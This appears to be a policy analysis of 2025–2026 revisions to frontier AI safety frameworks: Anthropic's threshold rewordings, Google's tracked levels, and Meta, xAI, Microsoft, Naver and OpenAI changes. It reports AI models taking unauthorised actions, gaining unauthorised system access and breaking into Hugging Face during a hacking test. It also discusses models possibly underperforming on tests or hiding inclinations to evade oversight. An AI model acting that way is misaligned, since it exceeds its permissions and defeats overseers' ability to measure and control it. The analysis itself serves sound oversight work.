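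The best reply to the charge is that people learn nothing useful from a promise the company will not keep. If Anthropic would have abandoned the pause as soon as it became expensive, people who counted on it were making a mistake, and an early withdrawal let them correct it. TheZvi accepts this and thanks Anthropic for saying in advance that it would not keep the promise. But he objects that people had already made important decisions based on the old text, and the withdrawal cannot undo those.

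The reply also rests on the assumption that the promise had no influence on what Anthropic would do. Breaking a public promise has consequences, which give a company a reason to keep it. Anthropic itself says the old policy led it to develop stronger safeguards against weapons misuse. Under pressure from staff and the public, Anthropic might have kept its promise to pause, so the promise could have been worth more than an accurate statement that it might not pause.

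In a second post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, TheZvi calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He cites the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who would regard voluntary self-governance as largely a failure if Anthropic did not meet its own recommendations while leading the field. In October Nathan Calvin, who had criticised OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, included version 3.0 in a list of grievances against Anthropic. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, TheZvi relays the reply of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who listed sacrifices the company had made for safety, including delaying Mythos. Those sacrifices are relevant evidence about the company's character, but outsiders cannot use them to determine when Anthropic would delay the next model.

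### Goals without penalties

Version 3.0 replaces some of the old pressure with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of goals with target dates. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic must report whether it meets them and will try not to make a goal easier just because it is falling short.

The early record is mixed. One goal was to find an internal method of breaking Anthropic's own weapons filters that did at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic completed this on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. Another goal concerned "moonshot" projects to protect models against the most powerful attackers. On 5 May, ten days before the first phase was due, Anthropic postponed it to 30 September. It said it had shifted resources to a broader security goal with greater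 benefits and had come to doubt whether isolated networks were feasible within one or two years.

Anthropic had to publish an explanation for missing the date. Under a hard commitment, the missed date might have stopped the next model. The explanation was more informative than most of Anthropic's changelog entries, but outsiders can't tell from it whether the new priority was better for security or just easier to achieve.

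### The threshold for automated AI research

The wording of the automated research threshold still affects outside review and the commitment to delay, because a model that reaches the threshold counts as "highly capable". Since February, Anthropic has reworded this threshold twice and the threshold for novel weapons once.

| Version | Threshold | Operative wording | Triggers earlier or later than before? |
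|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0, 24 February | Automated research | A model "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | |
| 3.1, 2 April | Automated research | Models could replace all research staff, or AI progress reaches "double the rate" expected without AI's help | Cannot be told |
| 3.4, 8 July | Automated research | As before, but progress must also be double "the fastest rate of extended progress" before AI contributed significantly | Later |
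| 3.0, 24 February | Novel weapons | "significantly help threat actors" make weapons far worse than COVID-19 | |
| 3.3, 26 May | Novel weapons | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" needed for weapons at least as bad as COVID-19 | Cannot be told |

The February wording was ambiguous because, as Anthropic acknowledged, doubling the speed of progress could mean doubling either the growth of AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) chose the first meaning. In its example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain, so a year at double the rate brings an 81-fold gain (9²). Twice as much research effort would not necessarily achieve that, so the chosen meaning is harder to satisfy.

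Version 3.1 also added a second way to reach the threshold, which applies if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. This addition can only make the threshold trigger earlier. The revision also replaced the fixed baseline of 2018 to 2024 with an estimate of how fast AI would be advancing now without AI's help. The threshold triggers later if that rate is higher than the old average, and earlier if it is lower. Nobody outside Anthropic can work out the net effect. Anthropic says on its website that neither update significantly changed the substance of the policy, but the policy's changelog mentions "some substantive changes" to this threshold.

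The July revision made the acceleration test harder to meet in some cases and never easier. Let *r* be the actual or expected rate of progress, *c* what the rate would be without AI's help, and *h* the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, measured over at least three generations of models. Version 3.1 required *r* ≥ 2*c*. Version 3.4 requires *r* to be at least twice the larger of *c* and *h*, which is a stricter test whenever *h* is greater than *c* and the same test otherwise.

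For instance, suppose the fastest earlier rate of progress was 1, progress without AI would have slowed to 0.6, and actual progress is 1.3. This would count as a doubling under the April wording, which put the threshold at 1.2, but not under the July wording, which puts it at 2. In July, Anthropic also replaced the requirement that the trend "could lead to" greater acceleration with a stricter one, that it must seem "likely to" do so.

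Anthropic explained that in this kind of case, where AI's contribution only offsets a slowdown from other causes, the overall pace stays about the same, and there may be good reason to expect that to continue. The change makes sense for a threshold meant to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. But AI would already account for more than half of such a company's progress, and the overall pace could jump if the other causes of the slowdown went away. The April wording would have given earlier warning of this situation.

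In August, Anthropic judged that its models, including Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2, had not reached this threshold. It reported that AI made its internal research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic found that the model was "well below" its human researchers and engineers and that the model's effect on the pace of progress was in line with current trends.

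Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, relaying Gizmodo's reporting, compares two versions of the documents Anthropic filed before its stock market listing. On 2 November Anthropic warned that it might be approaching the threshold, and on 10 November it indicated that the threshold should be treated as reached. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that the company had activated part of its policy.

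Playtech attributes the decision partly to Anthropic's forecasts for coming models. This is consistent with the threshold, which covers a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. Days earlier, according to ETV Bharat, METR had found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year before. That finding alone would not show whether the threshold had been met, because the threshold measures progress against what would have happened without AI and against the best earlier period, which may not be the previous year.

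In mid-November, version 3.4 was still the latest on Anthropic's website. Anthropic had raised this threshold in July but did not raise it again before deciding to treat it as reached.

### The threshold for novel weapons

The May revision of the weapons threshold lowered the amount of harm required but raised the amount of help the model must provide. In February, the weapons had to be capable of damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19, but since May comparable damage has been enough. Previously, the model had only to help significantly. Now it must take the place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred, so that a well-funded team could do everything from designing the agent to spreading it. Anthropic measures this against what the team could do with the best AI models of 2023.

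It is unclear whether the May revision makes the threshold trigger earlier, because that depends on what kind of model Anthropic builds first. A model that gives an expert team substantial help with one step towards a weapon much worse than COVID-19, but leaves the team needing a specialist for the rest, would have met the February threshold but would not meet the May one. The reverse is true of a model that can completely replace the specialist, but only for a weapon about as destructive as COVID-19.

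The first model Anthropic released under the new wording looks more like the first example. In the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, published two weeks after the revision, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not reached the threshold. That finding is close to the ability described in February, though it does not show that Mythos 5 would have met the old threshold, which also required a weapon far worse than COVID-19. Still, with a result like this, the change of wording could decide whether a model meets the threshold.

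Anthropic said the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern". This reasoning has some merit, because if a shortage of specialists is the main obstacle to such weapons, a model that supplies the expertise removes it. Anthropic does not mention in the changelog that the required harm fell or that the required ability rose. It made a matching change to the compliance framework it wrote for California's law.

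### What the August report revealed

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August, near the end of the six months allowed and exactly thirty days after its coverage date of 15 July. Claude Opus 5 came out between those two dates, so the report did not have to cover it.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's risk rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons also worsened, after the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous answers.

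Anthropic's rating for misalignment risk had been uncertain for some months. The *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, published in April between the two Risk Reports, rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". The system card for Mythos 5 first gave it as "low" in the summary and "very low" in the body, and on 25 June Anthropic corrected the summary to "very low". Seven weeks later, Anthropic settled on "low".

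Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the incidents behind that change, which regular reporting did not bring about by itself. On 30 July the company disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems three times, after an outside evaluator's misconfigured environment let them reach the internet. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online in one of its tests. Both disclosures came after the report's coverage date. Anthropic may include later information but does not promise that it will be complete, so a report limited to its coverage date could have left the rating at "very low". In the regular report, Anthropic did have to say what the incidents meant for its overall estimate, which it need not do in an incident notice.

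Model 2 is a better example of something the public might not otherwise have learned about. Anthropic described it as a "noticeable improvement" for many internal tasks and said staff used it heavily. It told Axios that it often trains exploratory models it does not intend to release. TheZvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. He suggests several possible reasons for keeping it private, including that it may be specialised for internal work or may be dangerous.

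Neither Anthropic's 2025 policy nor California's law would have required the company to publish this result, because it had not released the model. TheZvi had been sceptical of periodic reports but changed his mind. On his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase, he credits Anthropic with revealing a lot that it "did not have to disclose", some of it alarming. The credit holds only if Anthropic did not leave out the worst, which readers of the public copy cannot check.

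## April to July 2026: Google adds a lower level while Meta, Microsoft, xAI and Naver rewrite theirs

While Anthropic was moving its disclosures to a fixed schedule, Google kept its capability thresholds and added lower ones. Version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework, published on 17 April 2026, introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which a model reaches before it is dangerous enough for a Critical Capability Level. This is the clearest case of a developer lowering the threshold at which its duties begin. Meta, Microsoft, xAI and Naver also revised their frameworks between February and July. The changes below concern what those companies do at a threshold, how they decide that a risk is acceptable, and when they test or review.

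### Harm that is significant but not severe

Critical levels concern severe harm, while tracked levels concern harm that is "significant but not severe". Flynn and colleagues added a short note to their September 2025 post explaining that Google introduced the new levels to "spot and evaluate potential less extreme risks sooner".

Google DeepMind defined two tracked levels. A model reaches the first, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks that do significant harm. The critical level for these weapons covers the same people and kind of help, but the harm must be severe. A model reaches the second tracked level, for stealth and situational awareness, if it can learn enough about its surroundings, and get around basic oversight well enough, that Google "cannot rule out the model significantly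 undermining human control" without further mitigations.

Only the weapons level is wholly new. The tracked level for misalignment replaces a set of critical levels that Google DeepMind treated as exploratory in version 3.0. Version 3.1 also adds a process for deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Google therefore now has to act when a model reaches the tracked level, but it has to do less than it would at a critical level.

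Under version 3.1, a model below every level counts as an acceptable risk for further development and release. Before releasing a model at the tracked level for weapons outside the company, Google must develop and test safeguards, assess the remaining risk and get approval from an internal governance body. For a model at a critical level, it must also write a safety case. Google recommends minimum security for the model weights at each critical level but not at the tracked ones.

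Google calls this lighter response proportionate, which is reasonable for a lower level of harm. A company that had to write a full safety case at every level might be reluctant to add lower ones. But Google can use its argument about rivals at this level too. When assessing a model's remaining risk at the tracked level for weapons, it may consider whether another company has released a model at that level with weaker safeguards.

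The stealth level applies more widely because it also covers some unreleased models. Once a model reaches it, Google will periodically assess the risk from misalignment, including in sensitive internal uses such as building security infrastructure or automating AI research. If the risk from internal use is unacceptable, Google will add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. But Google may accept the risk without relying on safeguards if it judges the model very unlikely to have the inclinations that would make its abilities dangerous. Inclinations are probably harder to test than abilities, since a model inclined to evade oversight would have a reason to hide that inclination.

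### Tracked levels and alert thresholds

Tracked levels differ from the alert thresholds that Google already set just below its critical levels to warn that a model may be near one. A tracked level describes a danger that matters even if the model never reaches a critical level.

| | Alert threshold | Tracked Capability Level | Critical Capability Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| What reaching it means | A critical level may be near | Risk of significant harm without mitigations | Risk of severe harm without mitigations |
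| Dangers covered | All those with a critical level | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; stealth and situational awareness | The same weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research |
| Definition in the framework | No | Yes | Yes |
| What Google does | Draws up a response plan | Assesses remaining risk and approves it internally before release | The same, with a safety case |
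| How Google can change it | In a response plan, or if progress speeds up | By revising the framework | By revising the framework |

The last row matters for disclosure because Google has to edit a public document to redefine a tracked level, and California's rule on material modifications may then apply. Google can move an alert threshold without editing a public document or triggering that rule.

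Google has not added a tracked level for cyberattacks, although its models had already come close to the critical level. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), published in May, earlier models in the Gemini 3 series had reached the alert threshold for cyber. A tracked level would have been most immediately useful for cyberattacks, because Google would have had to state publicly what lesser degree of hacking ability concerned it. Google says it may add tracked levels for other risks later.

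### The first published results

Google does not have to publish anything when a model reaches a tracked level. It still aims to inform governments only when a model reaches a critical level, and then only under certain conditions.

In practice Google publishes more than this. Google DeepMind says on its website that it gives full test results in safety reports and summarises them in model cards, its name for system cards. California's law may also require some disclosure, because a company's release report must summarise assessments made under its own framework. But that law is about catastrophic risk, and Google could argue that it doesn't cover harm Google classes as less than severe. Even with both, the public might not learn about an unreleased model at the stealth level.

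Google's model cards for its Flash models did not report on the tracked levels at first. The May card for Gemini 3.5 Flash covered only the critical levels, and so did Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) in July. Both times, Google reasoned from Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier model that had not reached any critical level. It was confident that the Flash models were unlikely to reach one either, because they had no meaningful new capabilities or material gains in the relevant areas. Google also ran extra tests for hacking and found both models below the critical level.

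This reasoning works for an old threshold but not for a new, lower one. Suppose the critical level is 50 on some scale, the new tracked level is 40, and Google knows only that the earlier model scored below 50. A new model that is no more capable must also be below 50, but both models could be at 45, which is above the tracked level. To rule this out, Google would have to test one of them against the tracked level. It may have done so privately, but neither card includes a result.

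Google published such results in August, when Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reported that the model had reached neither tracked level and none of the critical ones. In September, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) inferred the same for the next model, again because it had no meaningful new capabilities or material gains in these areas. This time the inference covered the tracked levels too, because Google had tested Gemini 3.7 Flash against them. The August result also makes it less likely that the May and July models had crossed a tracked level without Google reporting it, since Gemini 3.7 Flash was generally more capable than either.

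### A weapons result that is hard to interpret

The weapons results for Gemini 3.7 Flash make it unclear how low the new level is. Google reported that it could rule out the tracked level "with reasonable confidence", but that the model had reached the alert threshold for the critical level. Since Google sets alert thresholds only marginally below critical levels, a reader would expect a model to pass the tracked level well before it triggered the alert.

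Google's explanations of the two results are also hard to reconcile. For the tracked level, it wrote that the model lacked the expert knowledge and practical depth to complete Google's "priority harm journeys", the steps from a plan to an attack. For the critical level, it wrote that some experts obtained accurate and usable information across the full journey in both scenarios it tested. Google kept the model below the critical level because average scores were modest and experts had to steer the model to get certain details.

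At least two explanations are possible. The tracked level may be above the alert threshold and very close to the critical level, and so give little early warning. Or Google may have used different scenarios for the two levels, so that the results are not on the same scale. That would be legitimate, because helping with a small chemical attack and helping with an epidemic may require different knowledge. But Google refers to "reference scenarios" in its framework without listing them, and it does not explain the order of the results on the card. The effect on safeguards was probably small, since Google said it was already applying mitigations against weapons misuse.

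The stealth result raises a different doubt, which is whether the model tried its hardest. Google found that Gemini 3.7 Flash could correctly tell when it was being tested but could not bypass the test's restrictions. Because the tracked level requires both abilities, Google concluded that the model had not reached it. That follows if the model was trying its hardest, but a model that knows it is being tested might not, and Google defines the level by what it cannot rule out. On the card, Google compares the model's performance with that of Gemini 3.1 Pro but gives no scores for stealth or situational awareness, so readers cannot judge how far below the level the model was.

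### What GovAI's reviewer thought

*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review on a blog by staff of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, is favourable overall. Its author, who was not speaking for GovAI as a whole, calls the tracked levels good practice and recommends that other companies consider something similar. Earlier versions of the framework tied required mitigations mainly to severe harm, so Google could in principle have waited to act until a model was close to that point.

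The reviewer's main complaint about the weapons level is that Google never explains how significant harm differs from severe harm, which is almost the only difference between the two weapons levels. A chemical attack that killed 60 people would be catastrophic under California's law, whose threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, but far below severe harm as OpenAI defines it, which starts at thousands of people. Google gives no figure, so a reader cannot tell whether a model that enabled such an attack would be at the tracked level or the critical one.

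The answer matters because at the critical level Google has to write a safety case, and its recommendation on security applies. If Google judged the harm to be merely significant, it could avoid both. The lower level is meant to catch models that would previously have triggered nothing, but its boundary is so vague that it could also take in models that belong in the level above. There is no sign that Google has used it this way. Defining the boundary by a number of deaths or an amount of damage would make this much harder.

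The reviewer also finds the stealth level too vague because Google does not say which tests it would use to decide whether a model has reached that level. The August card partly addresses this by showing that Google evaluates stealth and situational awareness separately, but it does not say what result would count as reaching the level. Other criticisms are that Google may involve external experts "as needed" without saying when or what they would see, and that its new governance section does not say who can block a release.

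Unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, however, Google chose not to write a separate compliance framework, and the reviewer tentatively welcomes this decision. Google's thresholds are therefore in one document and cannot conflict with a second set written for regulators.

### Stronger security at the critical levels

Version 3.1 also raised the security that Google recommends for models at the critical levels for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, from Security Level 2 on RAND's scale to what Google calls Security Level 2+. The new level adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. The extra measures may include background checks, dedicated insider-risk teams and round-the-clock incident response.

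Anthropic did the opposite in May 2025, when it excluded insiders with access to model weights from the people its ASL-3 security had to stop. Google's standard is a recommendation, though, and the company can accept a lower one if it judges the security adequate, for instance because other companies protect similar models to the same degree. None of the Flash models released between May and September had reached a critical level, so the new standard did not yet apply to them.

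### How the other revisions compare

Zhu compared each framework with the version before it and counted the material changes. Google's is one of two revisions in this group that strengthened more commitments than they weakened.

| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| Microsoft, first version to February 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 |
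| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 |

These counts are a rough guide to the direction of change. Each change counts once, whether it affects a ban on release or a minor procedure. Zhu also counts a commitment as weakened if it became stronger in one respect and weaker in another, which makes the first column larger. For Naver, he could compare the new text only with an English summary of the old one, so some of the nine additions may not be new.

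### Meta replaces a ban with a condition

Meta published version 2 of its framework, now called the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, on 7 April. The best-known change is that Meta's instruction for models that reach its High threshold went from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Under the old version, a model reached that threshold if it gave significant help towards a catastrophic outcome.

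The change is smaller than those two labels suggest. Under the old text, Meta also had to use mitigations to reduce the risk to moderate, so it could presumably have released a High model once it had done that. Under the new text, Meta will not release a High model unless it has "strong additional evidence" that the safeguards can withstand deliberate attacks and that the model with its safeguards poses no more than a moderate risk. The default has moved from withholding the model to releasing it on a condition, but Meta has also stated more clearly how good its evidence must be.

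Meta's new rule resembles the one that OpenAI dropped in April 2025. OpenAI dropped its rule because a low score after safeguards were applied did not show that the safeguards would stop a patient attacker. Meta addresses this problem directly by requiring safeguards to withstand attack. This requirement would be hardest to satisfy if Meta published a model's weights, because Google's framework notes that people who have the weights may be able to remove the safeguards.

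Whether the rule is looser in practice depends on what Meta accepts as strong evidence. Meta now has a published route to releasing a High model, and it judges for itself whether it has met the condition. A flat ban, even one with an implied exception, is easier for outsiders to enforce because they only have to see that the company released a High model, whereas under the new rule they would also have to assess the evidence.

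Meta disclosed the change in its changelog and quoted both the old and new instructions, so readers could see the difference at once. They could not do this with many of the revisions described above. The entry did not give a reason for the change. Meta also added far more commitments than any other company in this group, so this change alone would give a misleading picture of the whole revision.

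### xAI removes its limit on dishonesty

Until June, xAI required any model it released to have a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model will lie under pressure. xAI said it planned to add limits based on other benchmarks.

xAI removed the number in its 30 June revision. It now applies acceptance criteria, with a "margin of security", to each risk it identifies and to the overall risk. The passage Zhu quotes gives no figure for the criteria or the margin.

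The old limit was lenient, since a model that lied in 49 of 100 test cases would have passed, and even a low rate of lying would not have shown that the model was safe in other ways. The new criteria cover more risks, which is an improvement if xAI applies them strictly, and xAI may now require a much lower rate of dishonesty. But outsiders can't check the new criteria by running a benchmark, as anyone with access to the model could with the old limit. Zhu counts the change as a weakening, noting that a quantitative criterion became a qualitative one.

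xAI may have rewritten the passage to suit European rules, since "systemic risk" is the term used in the EU's code. But the code, in the passage that METR reproduces, asks for risk tiers that are "measurable", so it does not explain why xAI would drop a measurement. xAI published no account of the revision and gave no reason for it.

xAI was regularly using the framework shortly before this. Its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published in April, reports tests for weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation carried out under it. By then xAI had renamed the document the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework. METR had listed it in December as the Risk Management Framework, so someone looking for earlier versions would need to know both names.

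### Microsoft and Naver change their timing

In February, Microsoft switched from reviewing its framework every six months to reviewing it yearly. The switch changes no thresholds, but a poor one could now stay in place longer. If a test showed a month after a review that a threshold was too high, the next scheduled review could be eleven months away instead of five. Microsoft can still hold a review sooner, but it no longer promises to.

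Naver, a South Korean technology company, changed when it tests its models. Its 2024 framework set a goal of testing every three months, and sooner if a model's performance had increased sixfold. Version 2.0, published in July, drops both. Naver now assesses a system's likely impact before launch and evaluates the system again afterwards.

Naver said in its press release it was replacing a single criterion based on performance with separate ones for context, use and impact. There is a good argument for this, since the same model may be harmless when it summarises shopping reviews and dangerous when it gives medical advice. The sixfold rule also depended on a measure of "performance" that the old text did not define, at least in the English summary.

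But Naver could have kept the old rule and added the new criteria, because they serve different purposes. Under the old rule, Naver tested again after a sixfold increase, while context and use help it decide what to test for and how much the result matters. Under the new approach, a model could improve a great deal between launches without reaching any published point at which Naver has to retest it. OpenAI created a similar gap in 2025 when it stopped tying its tests to growth in computing power.

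The table lists the main changes by date, with the reason each company gave.

| Developer | Date in 2026 | What moved | Direction | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | February | Review of the framework, from every six months to at least every twelve | Loosened | To align with regulatory obligations |
| Meta | 7 April | Instruction at the High threshold, from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" | Mixed: release allowed on a condition, with a clearer standard of evidence | None in the changelog entry that announces it |
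| Google | 17 April | New tracked level for weapons, below the critical one | Tightened, with lighter duties than at the critical level | To find less extreme risks sooner |
| Google | 17 April | Stealth and situational awareness, from an exploratory critical level to a tracked level with duties | Mostly tightened | To find less extreme risks sooner |
| Google | 17 April | Recommended security at three sets of critical levels, from 2 to 2+ | Tightened | To protect against insiders and groups not working for a state |
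| xAI | 30 June | Condition for release, from a limit on dishonesty to criteria without a number | Vaguer but broader; Zhu counts it as weakened | None, and no account of the revision |
| Naver | July | Testing every three months or after a sixfold gain, replaced by assessment before and after launch | Loosened on timing | To use separate criteria for context, use and impact |

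## May 2025 to December 2026: acting before a threshold is shown to be crossed

Google, Meta, xAI and Naver edited their frameworks, which changed when their duties begin. Anthropic and OpenAI also changed this without rewording their frameworks, by acting on weaker evidence. At least four times between May 2025 and August 2026, one of these two companies strengthened its protections because it could not rule out that a model had reached a capability threshold. As in the hypothetical hacking test, classifying a model as a precaution can move the effective threshold further than editing the framework would.

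### Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with ASL-3 safeguards, without having shown that the model needed them. Anthropic said it had not determined whether the model had definitely passed the relevant threshold, CBRN-3, but could no longer clearly rule this out as it had for earlier models. CBRN-3 is the lower of Anthropic's two weapons thresholds.

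Anthropic had little choice but to act early, because its policy required it to argue that a model was far enough below a threshold. OpenAI's framework has no such rule, so OpenAI uses its discretion when it classifies a model early.

Biology was the first area in which OpenAI acted before a model was shown to have crossed a threshold. OpenAI recalled a year later that in June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold, it had published the steps it was taking, including stronger safeguards, more testing and tighter security. In July 2025 it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user, and treated it as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and called its decision precautionary.

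OpenAI took a similar approach to cybersecurity. In a post on cyber resilience, it wrote that it was "planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach 'High' levels". A High model could develop working remote attacks on well-defended systems using unknown flaws, or meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule out that level. That decision led to the complaint about whether the model also needed safeguards against misalignment.

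A company that plans for High builds safeguards before it needs them, but has to use them once it classifies a model as High. If OpenAI classified every new model as High just in case, the threshold would no longer distinguish between models.

Early classification also makes the labels harder to interpret. "High" now covers both models that have shown the ability and models that might have it. Readers therefore cannot tell from the date of OpenAI's first High model when AI first became able to help a novice make a biological weapon.

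### Astra: from "cannot rule out" to Critical

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached that conclusion the night before. OpenAI had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High.

A model can reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity in two ways. It can develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" (attacks through flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about) in "many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". It can also reach the threshold by planning and carrying out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a broad goal.

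In August OpenAI gave little public evidence on either point. It cited internal evaluations from the preceding few days and expert assessments, but published no scores. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* noted that OpenAI was still evaluating the model and had not classified it as Critical.

OpenAI made that classification on 1 September in *Path to Astra*, where OpenAI described the further evidence:

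- Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks.
- OpenAI worried that Astra had met those flaws in its training data, so it built a second test from 20 more recent, high-severity flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra got its own code to run far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, with far less output. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.
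- Experts set Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it built an attack that escaped the protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

The perfect score on ExploitBench is the weakest of these results as evidence of Critical capability, because the Critical threshold concerns unknown flaws and ExploitBench uses known ones. The two unreported flaws and the expert tests are much closer to the threshold's definition.

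OpenAI's published findings on Astra still do not match its definition word for word. OpenAI does not specify which of the two conditions Astra met, but its summary follows the first: Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". The published examples involve one browser, one operating system and V8, which is a small number to call "many". "Without a person guiding each step" also allows more human help than "without human intervention". OpenAI may have evidence that it cannot safely publish, since details of working attacks on widely used software would help attackers. If not, OpenAI read its definition generously, which in effect lowered the threshold. It could have defended a stricter reading if it had wanted to keep Astra at High.

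It is also unclear how much of the Critical regime applied before 1 September. On 7 August OpenAI paused only the internal Astra work that did not yet meet its new security controls. Because OpenAI listed those controls the same day, the partial pause may satisfy its promise to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI did not mention the promise in that announcement or in *Path to Astra*.

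### What acting early cost and gained

It is hard to tell how much acting early slowed OpenAI's work, because the company was also responding to an attack by its own agents. In July, agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards for what it does) for two weeks, and *Path to Astra* links this pause to the incident. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives both the incident and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

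The finding of 7 August did create some burdens for OpenAI. The company began to monitor all use of Astra with tools, whereas its new rules had previously covered only reinforcement learning and evaluations. It also required its strictest security for Astra, and on 18 August many projects were still waiting to move to environments that met that standard.

OpenAI said that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computation as the work being monitored, though this varies a lot between tasks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, calls this "a fifth of the machine", which overstates it. If monitored work took up 40% of a company's computing power, monitoring would add 8% to the total.

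The precautions also burdened users. OpenAI at first limited Astra's advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for misuse and slow or stop it, even when the work had nothing to do with cybersecurity. A person using ChatGPT might get a chance to review the flagged action, but a task running through OpenAI's programming interface would stop. The people hindered include defenders looking for flaws to fix.

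In return, the public learned that Astra might be Critical, 25 days before OpenAI determined whether it was. The announcement also gave government agencies and outside testers a reason to prepare. California's law would not have required it, because OpenAI had not released Astra.

The larger benefit of acting early was probably inside the company. A Critical model needs safeguards during its development, so a developer that waits for proof may discover that it has already run the model for weeks without them. OpenAI had stricter controls in place, or had paused the work, while it gathered the evidence. It also used the time to test its protections. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with attacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's other layers of protection would still need to catch the rest, about one attempt in twelve.

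### The freedom not to classify

OpenAI could have waited until 1 September without breaking any written rule about evidence. Developers can choose whether to classify a model early, and outsiders mostly hear about the cases where they do. TheZvi had already observed in his review of OpenAI's 2023 framework that the framework depended on OpenAI honouring its spirit and not gaming the metrics. Developers can also be selective in their caution. With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI applied it to hacking but not to autonomy.

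A "cannot rule out" standard can fail because a developer underestimates its model, as well as through bad faith. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, and that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. A developer that does not suspect a model is dangerous will not consider whether it can rule the danger out, so it will not take precautions.

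A rule like Anthropic's would help with both problems, since somebody has to write down why a model is safe and may notice a gap in the argument. But when the tests are inconclusive and the next safeguards are costly, a company can rewrite a compulsory rule instead of complying with it. Anthropic replaced its own policy in February 2026 in roughly those circumstances. A compulsory rule could also tempt a company to avoid tests that might raise doubts. A company with discretion has less reason to rewrite its framework, but outsiders then have nothing to enforce.

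### The promised new framework

The press reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI used a milder word in its post of 18 August, promising to "evolve" the framework so that it would combine monitoring, alignment and security across training and deployment, and better reflect what future models can do. It wanted an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current one, and planned to involve outside organisations. It gave no date and proposed no new capability thresholds.

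OpenAI did announce new requirements that apply at a capability level the framework does not mention. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools if the model has "Sol capability or higher". This works as a threshold, but OpenAI defines it by comparison with one of its own products and does not explain how it compares models.

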